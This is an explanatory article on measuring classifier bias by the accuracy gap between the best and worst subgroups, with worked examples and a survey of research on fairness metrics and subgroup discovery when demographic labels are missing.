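# Measuring algorithmic bias by the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroup when demographic labels are missing

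## What the accuracy gap is and why it is used

The accuracy gap measures how unevenly a machine-learning model performs across subgroups of its data. To calculate it in percentage points, a researcher splits the test data into subgroups, finds the model's accuracy on each, and subtracts the lowest accuracy from the highest. People who study algorithmic bias mostly apply it to classifiers, models that sort cases into categories.

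Take a classifier that predicts from a scan whether a patient has an enlarged heart. A hospital tests it on 1,000 patients in four subgroups, with these (invented) results:

| Subgroup | Patients | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| 2 | 300 | 279 | 93% |
| 3 | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| 4 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 909 | 90.9% |

The model is 91% accurate overall but wrong about three in ten patients in subgroup 4. The overall figure doesn't show this because those patients make up only a tenth of the data, so their errors have little effect on the average. The accuracy gap between the best subgroup (95%) and subgroup 4 (70%) is 25 points.

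The gap is calculated the same way whether the four subgroups are age bands, scanners, or clusters that an algorithm found in the images. But what the hospital can learn from the 25-point gap depends entirely on which of these the subgroups are, and most of the measure's problems come from this.

### The terms and their formulas

A subgroup is any defined part of the test data on which a researcher calculates accuracy separately. In symbols, it is the set of cases i for which some variable aᵢ equals g. A sensitive or protected attribute, usually written A, is a trait such as race, sex or age across which unequal treatment is a concern. The target label, Y, is the true answer that the model should predict (here, whether the heart is enlarged), and Ŷ is the model's prediction.

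In a yes/no task every test case falls into one of four boxes. A true positive (TP) is a yes that the model predicted as yes, and a false negative (FN) is a yes that it missed. A true negative (TN) is a no that it predicted as no, and a false positive (FP) is a false alarm. With n for the total number of cases in a group, the standard quantities are:

| Term | Formula | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
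| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | The share of cases that the model gets right |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / n | The share of a group whose true label is positive |
| Recall (true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | The share of the real positives that the model finds |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | The share of the real negatives that the model wrongly marks as positive |
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / n is equal in every group | Each group receives positive predictions at the same rate |
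| Equalized odds | TP / (TP + FN) is equal in every group, and so is FP / (FP + TN) | Each group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate |
| Accuracy parity | (TP + TN) / n is equal in every group | The model is equally accurate for each group, so the accuracy gap is zero |

When a task has more than two classes, each class has its own recall, which is the share of its true members that the model assigns to it.

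A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose that subgroup 1 contains 100 patients with enlarged hearts and 300 without, and that the model finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 10 of the 300. Subgroup 4 contains 45 patients with enlarged hearts and 55 without, and the model finds 20 of the 45 and wrongly flags 5 of the 55. The model marks 25% of each subgroup as positive, which is perfect demographic parity between the two, but its recall is 90% in subgroup 1 and 44% in subgroup 4. Demographic parity does not reflect this difference because, as the online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* points out, it depends only on the predictions and the groups, not on the true answers.

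### Why compare accuracy

Accuracy parity has not been popular among fairness researchers. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, attribute this to its failure to separate accuracy on people who go on to fail (by reoffending on parole, say) from accuracy on those who succeed. Accuracy treats detaining someone who posed no danger and releasing someone who did as the same kind of mistake. Defrance and De Bie (2023), who worked out which fairness requirements a classifier can meet at the same time, call the measure intuitive but object that it assumes positive and negative predictions have equal impact.

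In practice, a small accuracy gap can hide larger differences in the types of errors a model makes. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a model that predicts cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). For Black patients, its accuracy was only 3 points below average. Its recall was 13 points above average, so it caught a larger share of the patients who were ill, but its specificity was 5 points below average, so it also raised false alarms for a larger share of those who were healthy. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have seen the 3-point difference and probably not investigated further.

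The case for the measure is stronger where no class is naturally the "positive" one. Most fairness research has dealt with handing out goods and burdens, such as college places or bail, where a wrong yes and a wrong no are not equally bad. *Fairly Accurate* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2024) instead deals with software that detects which demographic group a toxic post is about. Labeling an attack on Latinx people as an attack on Black people is as bad as the reverse mistake, and Gupta and colleagues argue that equal protection requires equal accuracy.

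Convenience is probably another reason people use the accuracy gap. Most classification papers already report accuracy, and it can be computed for any number of classes without choosing one as the positive class.

### Why datasets lack demographic labels

Most fairness research has assumed that the data include the sensitive attribute for each case. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that this assumption often fails in practice because of privacy, legal and regulatory constraints.

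Some legal rules stop an organisation from collecting the attribute at all, while others restrict how it may use or share existing data. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that privacy concerns can limit the sharing of such data between government agencies. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) notes that rules requiring equal treatment prohibit the use of sensitive attributes in making decisions.

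In a well-known case from 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, looked for racial disparities in auto lending. It estimated borrowers' race with a statistical model that used Census data on names and locations.

Medical datasets can also lack labels such as race or sex. According to Cai and colleagues, researchers who pool patient records from several hospitals must de-identify protected information to comply with laws such as the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. Some medical datasets do include these labels, and the cardiomegaly study could compare Black patients with the average because its data recorded race.

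Even where the law allows researchers to ask about a trait such as sexual orientation, people may prefer not to answer. If disclosure is optional, those who disclose may differ from those who do not, so a disparity measured among them may not hold for everyone else.

Collectors of image datasets take photographs from the web in bulk, often with no opportunity to ask the people in them for demographic information. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) surveyed the public face datasets of the time and found that several had no race labels, including CelebA, with about 200,000 celebrity photographs, and IMDB-WIKI, with about 500,000. To measure how skewed the unlabelled datasets were, they had to annotate 3,000 randomly chosen faces from each.

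The FairFace dataset has labels for race, gender and age group, but the people pictured did not supply them. Three crowdworkers judged each face, and a label was kept if at least two of them agreed. A model then flagged doubtful cases for a manual check. Text can be labeled in much the same way. In the collection of posts that Gupta and colleagues used, the demographic labels record which groups the annotators agreed a post was about. Labels like these describe how strangers perceived someone, which may differ from what that person would have reported.

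### Two situations that are easy to confuse

Researchers use the accuracy gap when a dataset records no sensitive attribute, or when the sensitive attribute is what the model predicts.

A demographic gap, meaning an accuracy gap between demographic groups of people, requires demographic labels just as much as demographic parity and equalized odds do. Accuracy for the whole test set can be calculated from predictions and true answers alone, but calculating the gap in accuracy between men and women also requires knowing which cases are men and which are women. Missing demographic labels are therefore not a reason to choose a demographic gap over other group measures.

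Work on fairness with few labels has the same problem. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) proposes a way to train models when demographic data are scarce, but it still assumes true sensitive attributes in the test set in order to check the result. The paper lists this as a limitation, since in several practical settings the test set will not have them either. The 2026 paper on gender imputation states that with no demographic information and no assumptions, problems of algorithmic fairness are "largely intractable".

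So if the labels are missing, the subgroups have to come from somewhere else. Several sources are in use:

- An algorithm can search for them. The cardiomegaly study did this and found 15 subgroups, across which accuracy ran from 61% to 92%. Across the 17 subgroups that the recorded patient data defined, it ran only from 80% to 94%. The wider spread may partly reflect how common the condition was, since its prevalence in the discovered subgroups varied from 8% to 61%.
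- A researcher can refuse to pick any particular subgroups and consider all of them. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) takes this route for data without demographic information. Its measure is the largest weighted difference, over every possible group, between the group's average loss (a numerical penalty for errors) and the population's.
- The classes themselves can serve as subgroups. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and treated the digit in each image as a proxy for a demographic group. The 3s and the 7s stood in for different kinds of people.

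When the subgroups are the classes themselves, the accuracy gap is a class gap. The model is right about a true member of a class exactly when it assigns that member to the class, so accuracy on a class equals the class's recall. The class gap is therefore the highest class recall minus the lowest.

Class gaps can be large even on data with nothing sensitive in it. CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained model got 91.4% of the automobiles right and 62.5% of the cats, a class gap of 28.9 points. The paper calls such disparities a fairness risk in real-world deployments. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had taken a similar view in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, and showed that the differences appear even when every class has the same number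 of training images. They attributed the differences to some classes looking alike, especially cats and dogs. They were concerned about self-driving cars, where good average accuracy is not enough if the weak class is "human". That is a sound reason to measure class gaps, but cats and automobiles are not groups of people, and using a gap between them to support a claim about how a model treats women or older patients requires further evidence.

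When the sensitive attribute is the target label, the accuracy gap between classes is also the gap between demographic groups. This was the case when Kärkkäinen and Joo trained models to classify faces as male or female. They had the demographic labels, but they could not use equalized odds to compare genders, because it compares groups that share a true label, and everyone whose true label is "female" belongs to the same gender group. They used equal accuracy instead, though they could still use equalized odds to compare races. On photographs from new sources, the model they trained on an older dataset, LFWA+, had an accuracy gap of 32 points between men and women, compared with under 1 point for the model trained on FairFace.

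The task that Gupta and colleagues studied is of this type as well, since the labels that their model predicts are demographic groups.

The two situations are confused because both often use the same formula. A paper on classifying digits and a paper on classifying gender may each report the highest class recall minus the lowest, but only the gender paper has measured a difference between groups of people.

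### One measure under many names

The measure has at least half a dozen names because researchers in different fields developed it separately. Some of the names refer to a requirement that a model either meets or fails, while others refer to how far the model falls short.

Berk and colleagues called the requirement that accuracy be equal across groups "overall accuracy equality". They connected it with "accuracy equity", a term from the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. That term referred to a different statistic, the area under the ROC curve, which summarises how well a score ranks people by risk. In 2019 Kärkkäinen and Joo defined the maximum accuracy disparity, which is the logarithm of a ratio of accuracies, whereas the accuracy gap is a difference.

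Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, defined the maximum class-wise discrepancy as the highest class accuracy minus the lowest. They were studying how well models classify deliberately altered images, and their work did not involve demographic groups. *Adaptation and Generalization for Unknown Sensitive Factors of Variations* (2021) applied the same subtraction to subpopulations and called the result the "accuracy gap". It also reported the lowest subgroup accuracy by itself, now usually called worst-group accuracy, and linked it to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them.

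*(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness* (2023) uses an overall accuracy difference between a "privileged" and an "unprivileged" group. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues listed six names for the same measure in a passage headed "Same Usage, Very Many Monikers". They used one of them, "accuracy difference", for the size of the shortfall. It is one named group's accuracy minus another's, so it can be negative.

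*FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that read retinal images, still reports an "accuracy gap" alongside gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds. It warns that these measures are descriptive and do not identify causes.

Software libraries now include the measure. PyTorch's Ignite library added *SubgroupAccuracyDifference* in version 0.5.4. It returns the largest difference in accuracy between any two subgroups, which its documentation equates with overall accuracy equality. Fairlearn, a Python library for fairness assessment, has a general tool that calculates a chosen metric for each group and then the largest difference between groups. Both require the user to supply each case's group, as `group_labels` in Ignite and `sensitive_features` in Fairlearn.

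## Checking which fairness measures a dataset allows

Ignite and Fairlearn return a gap for whatever groups the user supplies, including groups for which the gap means very little. A researcher should therefore check the dataset before choosing a measure. There are three questions, and they have to come in this order because the answer to one can make the next unnecessary:

1. Does the test set record the sensitive attribute?
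2. Is that attribute something other than the target label?
3. Does the test set contain true labels?

| Attribute recorded? | Different from the target? | True labels? | What a researcher can calculate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Doesn't arise | Yes | Overall accuracy and the class gap, but no comparison of demographic groups |
| Yes | Yes | No | Demographic parity |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Demographic parity, equalized odds and the demographic gap |
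| Yes | No, and each person has one label | Yes, the attribute itself | The accuracy gap, which is now a gap in class recall |
| Yes | No, but each case can have several labels | Yes, the attribute itself | Recall, false positive rate and accuracy for each label |

The first question is whether the test set has demographic labels, because fairness measures compare groups using that data. A lender can leave sex out of its model and still measure how the model treats women, as long as the test records include each person's sex.

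The answer to the second question depends on both the attribute and the target, so it can vary within a single dataset. For example, if a researcher uses FairFace to test a gender classifier, race and age pass this check but gender fails.

True labels are often missing too. A lender finds out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it granted the loan. Equalized odds and accuracy both compare predictions with true labels, so without those labels only demographic parity can be measured. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) counts this as an advantage of demographic parity. The paper also proves that "demographic population representativity", which some legal frameworks recommend, is equivalent to demographic parity.

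*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) describes demographic parity as suitable when true labels exist but are unreliable. Arrest records, for example, may reflect where the police patrol as well as who committed crimes.

But the data may allow a measure that isn't appropriate. As Grazioso and colleagues point out, clinicians have no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis for men and women when the disease is more common in one sex. A hospital without confirmed diagnoses could calculate only demographic parity, and it couldn't tell whether a difference between the sexes came from the model or the disease.

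If the answer to all three questions is yes, the usual measures are all available, however many classes there are. Grazioso and colleagues give versions for any number of classes and groups. Each requires some probability to be the same for every group a:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = k | A = a), for each class k.
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, A = a), for each true class j and each predicted class k.
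- Predictive parity: P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, A = a), for each class k. This is the class's precision, the share of cases assigned to a class that really belong to it.
- Accuracy parity: P(Ŷ = Y | A = a).

Most fairness measures were first defined for yes/no tasks, and people sometimes apply them to tasks with more classes by keeping one class and merging the rest. Grazioso and colleagues tested this on Adult, a standard income dataset, after sorting the people in it into three classes by income and education. With all three classes, the accuracy gap between men and women was 3.7 points. When they kept one class and merged the predictions for the other two, the gap was 1.6, 3.8 or 12.5 points, depending on which class they kept.

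When classes are merged, confusing one with another no longer counts as a mistake. If the model makes more of those mistakes for one sex, that sex's accuracy rises more and the gap changes, even though the model hasn't changed. A researcher should calculate the gap on the classes the model predicts.

### When the sensitive attribute is the target

In race classification, each person has one label, their race, which is also the sensitive attribute. This means A = Y, so a test set that records race also contains the true labels. Most of the measures above do not work in this case, each for a different reason.

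Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of A. Since A is Y, they would have to be independent of the true class. Write πₖ for the share of people in class k, and qₖ for the share of predictions that go to class k. Under independence, the model is right about a member of class k with probability qₖ, so with K classes

accuracy = π₁q₁ + π₂q₂ + … + π_K q_K ≤ the largest πₖ.

The inequality holds because the q's add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the class shares and can't exceed the largest share. A model reaches this limit by giving everyone the label of the largest class. With seven race groups of equal size, the limit is 1/7, or about 14%, the same as random guessing.

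*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a more general result for two groups. Under demographic parity, their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. This is because a group's error rate can't be smaller than the difference between its base rate and its rate of positive predictions, and demographic parity makes the rate of positive predictions the same for both groups. When the label is group membership, one group has a base rate of 1 and the other has a base rate of 0, so the error rates add up to at least 1. A gender classifier that satisfied demographic parity and was wrong about 10% of men would have to be wrong about at least 90% of women.

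Accuracy parity doesn't have this defect, since a perfect model is 100% accurate on every group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) offers it as an alternative to demographic parity for this reason.

Equalized odds can't be calculated here because P(Ŷ = k | Y = Latino, A = Black) is undefined. Kärkkäinen and Joo couldn't use it to compare genders for the same reason. The model neither meets nor violates the requirement, so even if a program reports a difference of zero, that doesn't mean the model passes.

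Predictive parity can be computed, but the result is useless. Among people the model labels as Latino, the label is always right for those who are Latino and always wrong for those who are Black, so precision is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. A single such mistake is enough to violate the requirement of equal precision, however good the model is otherwise.

That leaves the accuracy gap, which in race classification is the class gap.

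Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their race classifier on faces from tweets, news photographs and pictures of protests. Averaged over the three sources, the model trained on FairFace correctly classified 92.8% of White faces, 81.5% of Black faces, 37.6% of Southeast Asian faces and 24.7% of Latino faces, a gap of 68.1 points between the best and worst groups. Its overall accuracy was still 81.5% because most of the test faces were White. For gender classification, training on the same racially balanced data had produced a gap of under 1 point, so balanced data led to similar accuracy across groups for one target but not the other.

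More recent systems have the same problem. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested six models that answer questions about images by gradually filling in masked words, and found near-zero accuracy for some racial groups on a balanced subset of FairFace. When the worst group's recall is close to zero, the gap roughly equals the best group's recall.

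### What a gap in recall leaves out

Recall doesn't count the people a model wrongly adds to a class, and a model can close the accuracy gap by wrongly adding more people.

Suppose that 900 people belong to class A and 100 to class B. The model gives each person a score and assigns them to B if the score is above a threshold. Its developers then lower the threshold:

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
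| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall for A | 855/900 = 0.95 | 810/900 = 0.90 |
| Recall for B | 75/100 = 0.75 | 90/100 = 0.90 |
| Accuracy gap | 20 points | 0 points |
| People assigned to B | 75 + 45 = 120 | 90 + 90 = 180 |
| Precision for B | 75/120 = 0.625 | 90/180 = 0.50 |
| Overall accuracy | 93% | 90% |

The gap is now zero, but half of the people the model now assigns to B don't belong there. This is because A is larger than B, so each point of recall lost in A puts nine more people in B by mistake, while each point gained in B adds only one person correctly.

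The change is an improvement if the model is used to offer members of B a service that does no harm to anyone else, because it finds 90 of them instead of 75. But a model used to count them becomes less accurate, since its count rises from 120 to 180 when the true number is 100. Kärkkäinen and Joo note that marketers and social scientists use face classifiers for demographic surveys, and that over- or underestimating a group in these surveys may affect policy.

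The opposite pattern, high precision with very low recall, also occurs. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested several tools that infer race from names, in some cases with addresses, against the self-reported race of 19,998 North Carolina voters. When one model labelled a voter as Black, it was right 95.8% of the time (its precision), but it correctly labelled only 16.8% of the Black voters (its recall). A count based on its labels would show about 18 Black voters for every 100 Black voters in the sample.

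Precision also depends on each class's share of the test set, whereas recall doesn't, as long as the members of each class are typical. The voter sample had 5,000 Black and 5,000 White voters. In a population with a smaller share of Black voters, the same model would probably have lower precision for them, because there would be more non-Black voters to mislabel as Black for each Black voter.

Some models refuse to label some people. These refusals have to count as misses, because a class's recall is calculated over all of its true members. Pipal and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, gave a usable label to only 50.5% of the voters in the four main racial categories. Its accuracy was 89.3% on the voters it labelled, the highest of any tool, but 45.1% on all the voters, the lowest. If a researcher leaves refusals out, and the model refuses more often for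 one group than for another, the accuracy gap can look much smaller than it is.

A class gap is therefore hard to interpret without each class's precision and the number of cases that the model left unlabelled.

### Tasks with several labels per case

A toxic post can target more than one group. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Gupta and colleagues use a corpus of 44,816 posts, each labeled with the groups it targets: Asian, Black, Latinx, Middle Eastern, Native American, Pacific Islander and White. Their model has seven yes/no outputs, one for each group, and several can be yes for the same post.

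The sensitive attribute is still the target here, but the derivation for race classification doesn't apply, because it needed each case to have exactly one label. Here, each of the seven groups has a separate output. The Latinx output, for example, has positives (posts about Latinx people) and negatives (all other posts), so it has a true positive rate and a false positive rate. A researcher can check whether these rates are the same for all seven groups. This is equalized odds in a slightly loose sense, because every post counts towards every group's score instead of belonging to one group.

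Since equalized odds is available, choosing accuracy parity requires a reason to prefer it. Gupta and colleagues assume that all errors are equally bad, and give confusing Latinx and Black targets as their example.

That example shows that the groups are interchangeable, but not whether a miss is as bad as a false alarm. Mistaking a Latinx post for a Black one is both a miss on the Latinx output and a false alarm on the Black output. The model can also make either error alone, by naming no group or by adding a group that the post isn't about.

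A platform that uses the labels to send posts to specialist moderators might well care about the difference between a miss and a false alarm, because a miss may leave an attack online, while a false alarm may only waste a moderator's time. Gupta and colleagues give figures for two groups that both have an accuracy of 0.77. The first has 23 misses and 23 false alarms, and the second has 5 misses and 41 false alarms. Each has 46 errors, so if all errors are equally bad, the model serves the groups equally well. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted totals are 138 and 66, so the first group suffers about twice as much harm as the second, even though accuracy parity still holds.

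The premise is plausible where the labels only help people search for posts about a group. For moderation, it needs evidence about how much harm each kind of error causes, which the Latinx and Black example doesn't provide.

Gupta and colleagues also measure performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of real negatives the model marks as negative). This measure suits the corpus because only 2,358 posts, roughly 5%, are about Pacific Islanders. An output that was always no would be about 95% accurate without identifying any of those posts, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

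But balanced accuracy doesn't treat individual errors as equally bad. The Pacific Islander output has about 18 negatives for every positive, so one miss lowers the score about as much as 18 false alarms. On the Black output, where about half of the posts are positives, a miss and a false alarm count nearly the same. Balanced accuracy is still the better choice for this corpus, though this unequal weighting is hard to reconcile with the original argument for using accuracy.

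To train a model for accuracy parity, Gupta and colleagues needed a loss function, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Accuracy itself won't do. It changes only when an output crosses the threshold between no and yes, so it gives training no indication of which small adjustments would help. They use cross-entropy instead, which changes smoothly with the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and add a penalty for differences between groups:

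loss = overall error + λ × the sum of (Eᵢ − Eⱼ)² over all pairs of groups

Here Eᵢ is the cross-entropy for group i, weighted so that positives and negatives count equally, and λ sets the weight of the differences relative to the overall error. Seven groups make 21 pairs.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Gupta and colleagues described this loss as having a one-to-one correspondence with accuracy parity, which is too strong. A model could give the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every post for one group, and 0.9 on half of the posts and 0.4 on the rest for another. The average cross-entropy is 0.51 for both groups, so the penalty is zero, yet the model is 100% accurate for the first group and 50% for the second.

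The better evidence for the loss is that it reduced the gap in balanced accuracy across the seven groups to 5.5 points, compared with 21.9 for an ordinary loss and 11.4 for a rival fairness loss. The comparison somewhat favours the proposed loss, because the earlier fairness losses discussed in the paper target false negative or false positive rates, not accuracy. The penalty also shrinks when the model gets worse for the best-served group, so the smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the worst-served group gained.

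## Choosing subgroups without demographic labels

Without demographic labels, the choice of subgroups is up to the researcher, and it can change the accuracy gap a great deal. Take the hospital's 1,000 patients again, of whom the model got 909 right. Suppose that 300 of them have enlarged hearts, and that the hospital has two sites, North and South, each with some old scanners and some new ones. The same (invented) predictions then give four different gaps:

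| Division | Best subgroup | Worst subgroup | Accuracy gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By true class | Healthy: 660/700 = 94.3% | Enlarged heart: 249/300 = 83.0% | 11.3 points |
| By site | North: 456/500 = 91.2% | South: 453/500 = 90.6% | 0.6 points |
| By scanner | New: 741/800 = 92.6% | Old: 168/200 = 84.0% | 8.6 points |
| By scanner and site | New at North: 428/450 = 95.1% | Old at North: 28/50 = 56.0% | 39.1 points |

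The model is slightly less accurate at South than at North overall, but it is least accurate for North patients scanned on old scanners. It is right for 140 of the 150 patients (93.3%) scanned on South's old scanners. A hospital that compared only the sites would see no problem. If it compared only the scanners, it might replace the old ones at both sites.

Splitting subgroups can widen the gap but never narrow it. A subgroup's accuracy is the average of its parts' accuracies, weighted by their sizes, so at least one part does no better than the whole and at least one does no worse. For instance, the 84.0% accuracy for old scanners is the weighted average of 56.0% for 50 patients and 93.3% for 150. Splitting therefore can't raise the lowest accuracy or lower the highest. If every patient is a separate subgroup, each accuracy is 0% or 100%, so any model that is right for some patients and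 wrong for others has a gap of 100 points.

A gap across fifteen subgroups isn't comparable with a gap across two, so it is sensible to report results for more than one way of dividing the same people. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) does this for three datasets, giving each model's worst-group error under several divisions.

### The predicted classes

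Using the classes as subgroups requires no extra labelling, since every labelled test set already contains them. An accuracy gap between classes shows which ones the model tends to misclassify.

*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* uses the ten MNIST digits as stand-ins for groups of people and measures a gap in privacy rather than accuracy. For each digit, it estimates how much better than chance an attacker could tell whether an image had been in the training data, then subtracts the lowest estimate from the highest. The gap was 4.9 points for its most complex model under ordinary training.

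Digits are a reasonable test bed for a method like this because the groups are known and can be made equal in size, but they don't show how large the accuracy gap would be between groups of people. The same study found a gap of 1.75 points among five ethnic groups in UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, which is smaller than one would expect from the digits alone. The datasets differ in many other ways, though, and the gap between the best and worst group tends to be larger with ten groups than with five.

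Class gaps can also miss a demographic gap entirely. Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of men and 15% of women in every class, and half of each class are women. Its accuracy is 90% on every class, so the class gap is zero while the demographic gap is 10 points. Checking whether class gaps track demographic gaps in real data requires demographic labels.

### Data that the records already contain

Many datasets record where each case came from, such as the hospital, device, region or language. If a model is less accurate on images from one scanner than on those from another, a hospital can act on that without knowing the patients' race or sex. The lower accuracy may also affect some groups of patients more than others, if they tend to use different sites, but the scanner data alone can't show this.

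Researchers can compute some of these variables from the files themselves. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) uses the brightness of face photographs to estimate lighting and a standard measure of sharpness to estimate image quality, and sorts each into low, medium and high.

A numerical variable such as age raises the question of where to divide it. An unlucky choice of age bands can hide a small subgroup on which the model does badly. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, avoids choosing the bands in advance by adapting a method that psychologists use to check whether test questions are equally hard for different groups. One of his examples is software that grades essays, where the records might include the writer's age, education and native language. For age, one version of the method works like this:

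1. Put the essays in order of the writer's age.
2. For each essay, take the predicted score minus the true score, and subtract the average of that difference over all essays.
3. Add up the results from the youngest writer to the oldest. If the errors have nothing to do with age, the running total stays fairly close to zero. If the software overrates young writers and underrates old ones, the total climbs a long way before it comes back down.
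4. If the total strays further from zero than chance would explain, split the essays at the age where it was furthest away, and repeat the test within each part.

A second test looks for differences in how scattered the errors are. The software might mark non-native speakers down consistently, or it might grade some of them correctly and others almost at random. Both problems lower its accuracy for non-native speakers, so we can't distinguish them by the accuracy gap, but they probably need different remedies.

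These searches can find only subgroups defined by recorded variables. They also get harder as the number of variables grows, because the worst subgroup may be defined by a combination of variables, like the old scanners at North. With p yes/no attributes, there are up to 3^p subgroups, because each attribute can be set to yes, set to no or left out of the definition. Ten attributes give up to 59,049 subgroups. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 combinations of six demographic attributes, which include nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. A test set of 10,000 people would have an average of about four people per combination.

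In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) compare two sets of cases, such as the people a model approved and the people it rejected. They use an optimization program to find the subgroup whose share of one set differs most from its share of the other, without listing every combination of attributes. The number of cases needed for a given precision grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of subgroups grows exponentially. The guarantee is still loose, since with ten attributes and 10,000 cases in each set, their formula allows the true difference to exceed the measured one by about 14 percentage points at 90% confidence.

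*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) proves that this search finds the same subgroup as an earlier measure by Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies a subgroup's difference from the average by the subgroup's share of the data. The proof is about rates of positive predictions, but the algebra works for any yes/no outcome, so a researcher can apply it to accuracy by comparing correct and incorrect predictions.

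At the hospital, that search would select patients scanned on North's new scanners, the best-served subgroup. These 450 patients had about 19 fewer errors than expected from the overall error rate, while the 50 patients on North's old scanners had about 17 more. Multiplying by size gives the two subgroups similar scores, though accuracy is 35 points below average on the old scanners and only 4 points above average on the new ones. A search restricted to subgroups with below-average accuracy would select the patients on the old scanners.

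### What the CIFA audit needed

Aslam and colleagues went on to combine visual conditions with demographic attributes. They tested models that classify faces as male or female, and formed subgroups from race, age, lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. The results for one model on UTKFace show how much the combinations matter:

| Subgroups | Worst subgroup | Accuracy | Points below overall accuracy |
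| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All faces together | None | 92.3% | 0 |
| One visual condition at a time | Brightly lit faces | 86.6% | 5.8 |
| Demographic and visual attributes combined | One combination | 65.9% | 26.4 |

The 26.4 points are the overall accuracy minus the worst subgroup's, so the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups is larger. However, the worst subgroup's accuracy of 65.91% could come from as few as 44 faces, with 29 classified correctly. If the subgroup was that small, chance could account for a fair part of the difference.

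Every subgroup in the CIFA audit is a combination of attributes, such as race and age, that the researchers had already recorded or computed. The audit therefore can't find unlabelled subgroups, although the paper's full title describes CIFA as a method for "hidden subgroup discovery". Without demographic labels, the researchers could have combined the visual conditions with one another but not with race or age.

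Finer subgroups cannot narrow the accuracy gap if they divide up the coarser ones completely, but otherwise they can. On CelebA, Aslam and colleagues leave out combinations with too few faces, and their combinations need not split up the blurry photographs at all. This may explain why the same type of model was 89.3% accurate on blurry photographs but 91.4% accurate on the worst combination. Leaving out small subgroups makes the remaining figures more reliable, but it can also remove the worst-served people from the audit.

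### Clusters of errors

Sometimes nobody recorded the attribute that matters. Models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays can learn to rely on chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition. They then miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet, the patients who most need a diagnosis. Hospitals often don't record whether an X-ray shows a drain.

Slice discovery algorithms look for subgroups like this in the data itself. A slice is a set of cases with something in common, and the aim is to find slices on which the model does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, do it in three steps:

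1. **Embed.** A separate model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content have similar numbers. Domino uses models such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text and can also turn a phrase into numbers of the same kind.
2. **Slice.** The algorithm assumes that each image belongs to one of several clusters. Each cluster has a typical embedding, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The algorithm adjusts all of these until they fit the data as well as possible. A cluster might therefore contain X-rays that look alike, that mostly show collapsed lungs and that the model mostly called healthy.
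3. **Describe.** It averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding matches the result best.

A setting in the second step controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the image content. *AIA²* (2026), which clusters texts in a similar way, explains that both are necessary because clustering by content alone leaves out what the model does, and clustering by predictions alone puts unrelated cases together.

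Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they had created, each with a known slice that the model handled badly. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They warn that a tool like this could give people a false sense of security, and that embeddings learned from web data may carry social biases that affect which groups it finds. *CB-SLICE* (2026) forms clusters from the errors alone and recovers known slices better than earlier methods, but it works only with models that first predict concepts a person can name and then base their answer on those concepts.

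When an algorithm uses a model's errors to form clusters, low accuracy in one cluster is weak evidence of bias by itself. If the algorithm gives the errors enough weight, one cluster can contain only mistakes and another only correct predictions, so the gap is 100 points regardless of the model's overall accuracy. The evidence is stronger if someone can describe the low-accuracy cluster in words and the model also does badly on new cases that fit the description.

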